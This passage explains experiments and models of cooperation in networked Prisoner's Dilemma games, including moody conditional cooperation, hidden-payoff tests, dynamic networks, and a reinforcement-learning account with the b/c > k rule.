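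If people follow this rule, the network may not matter. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, modelled a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The Zaragoza experiment later agreed with this prediction, although the model did not reproduce the slow decline.

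Grujić and Lenaerts tested the role of payoffs more directly by hiding them from some players. They showed 80 players what their neighbours did and earned, and 64 players only what their neighbours did. The overall pattern of cooperation was similar in both groups, but a payoff gap of 10 points multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.9 when players could see their neighbours' earnings, compared with 1.3 when they could not. Payoffs therefore influence decisions, although the researchers note that players who saw a large gap may have reacted emotionally instead of deliberately copying success. Their analysis also overstates the statistical certainty because it treated each person's 50 decisions as independent observations.

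The same players were also moody, meaning that their choices depended on their own previous move. Having cooperated in the previous round raised their probability of cooperating by about 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour added less than three.

Moody conditional cooperation cannot be the whole explanation if people respond the same way whatever the payoffs, because people in Rand and colleagues' experiment cooperated more in games with a lower r. The response does seem to change with the game. Players surrounded by defectors gave up cooperating much more readily in the German experiment, where cooperating among defectors cost money, than in the weak dilemmas played in Spain.

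Players who keep meeting the same neighbours can also reciprocate. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues that local interaction supports cooperation by making direct reciprocity possible. This works best between two people. When Grujić, Eke and Cabrales had groups of two to five play repeated dilemmas, cooperation in pairs fell at first and then rose above 80%, a pattern that larger groups did not show. A player with several neighbours can punish a defector only by defecting against all of them, including those who cooperated. This could explain why cooperation is harder with more neighbours, even if players don't copy successful players.

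Letting people choose their neighbours removes this difficulty. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), players who could change their links often dropped defectors and sought out cooperators, and cooperation stayed high. Cooperation broke down when players could change links only rarely.

### Learning from one's own payoff

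Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, reproduced the main pattern with simulated players who never look at their neighbours' payoffs. Each player has a probability p of cooperating and an aspiration level A, the payoff it regards as satisfactory. After a round with an average payoff π per neighbour, it calculates

s = tanh[β(π − A)],

which lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the payoff was satisfactory. A player who cooperated then changes p to p + (1 − p)s if s is positive and to p + ps if s is negative. Satisfaction thus makes cooperation more likely next time and disappointment makes it less likely. After defecting, the adjustment goes the other way.

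Ezaki and Masuda set A = 1, β = 0.2 and c = 1, started every player at p = 0.8 and had players make the opposite of their intended move 5% of the time. With two neighbours, a cooperator's first adjustment depends on b/c:

| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff at b/c = 2 (r = 1) | New p | Payoff at b/c = 6 (r = 0.2) | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.84 |
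| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.93 |

At b/c = 2, even a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours is only just satisfied, so nothing strengthens the habit of cooperating. At b/c = 6, one cooperating neighbour is enough to strengthen it, so adjacent cooperators encourage each other to continue. A fixed ring keeps them together, while shuffling separates them. In simulations of 100 players over 50 rounds, cooperation was higher on the fixed ring than on the shuffled ring at b/c = 6, but not at b/c = 2. The advantage held for a fairly wide range of aspirations and error rates and shrank as the number of neighbours grew. Earlier work showed that the same kind of learning can also produce moody conditional cooperation.

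This model can resemble the rule b/c > k because a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b/k − c per neighbour, which is satisfactory if b > k(c + A). If players aspire only to do better than nothing (A = 0), this becomes b/c > k, or r < 1/(k − 1). Rand and colleagues similarly note that, for conditional cooperators, the benefit from one cooperating neighbour covers the cost of cooperating with all k when b/c > k. With the A = 1 that Ezaki and Masuda used, one neighbour is enough only if b/c > 2k, and two values of b/c are too few to show where their model's limit lies.

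The rule b/c > k held in Rand and colleagues' experiment, which supports the prediction that fixed networks help cooperation when r is low and neighbours are few. Several mechanisms lead to that prediction, so the result does not confirm that people copy better-paid neighbours.

The mechanisms make different predictions when players cannot see their neighbours' earnings. Players then cannot copy successful neighbours, so Rand and colleagues would not expect stable cooperation even at b/c > k. Players who learn from their own payoffs would behave as before. Grujić and Lenaerts found that hiding earnings made little difference to cooperation. However, they used b/c = 5 on a lattice that required 7, so the copying theory predicted a decline whether or not players could see earnings.
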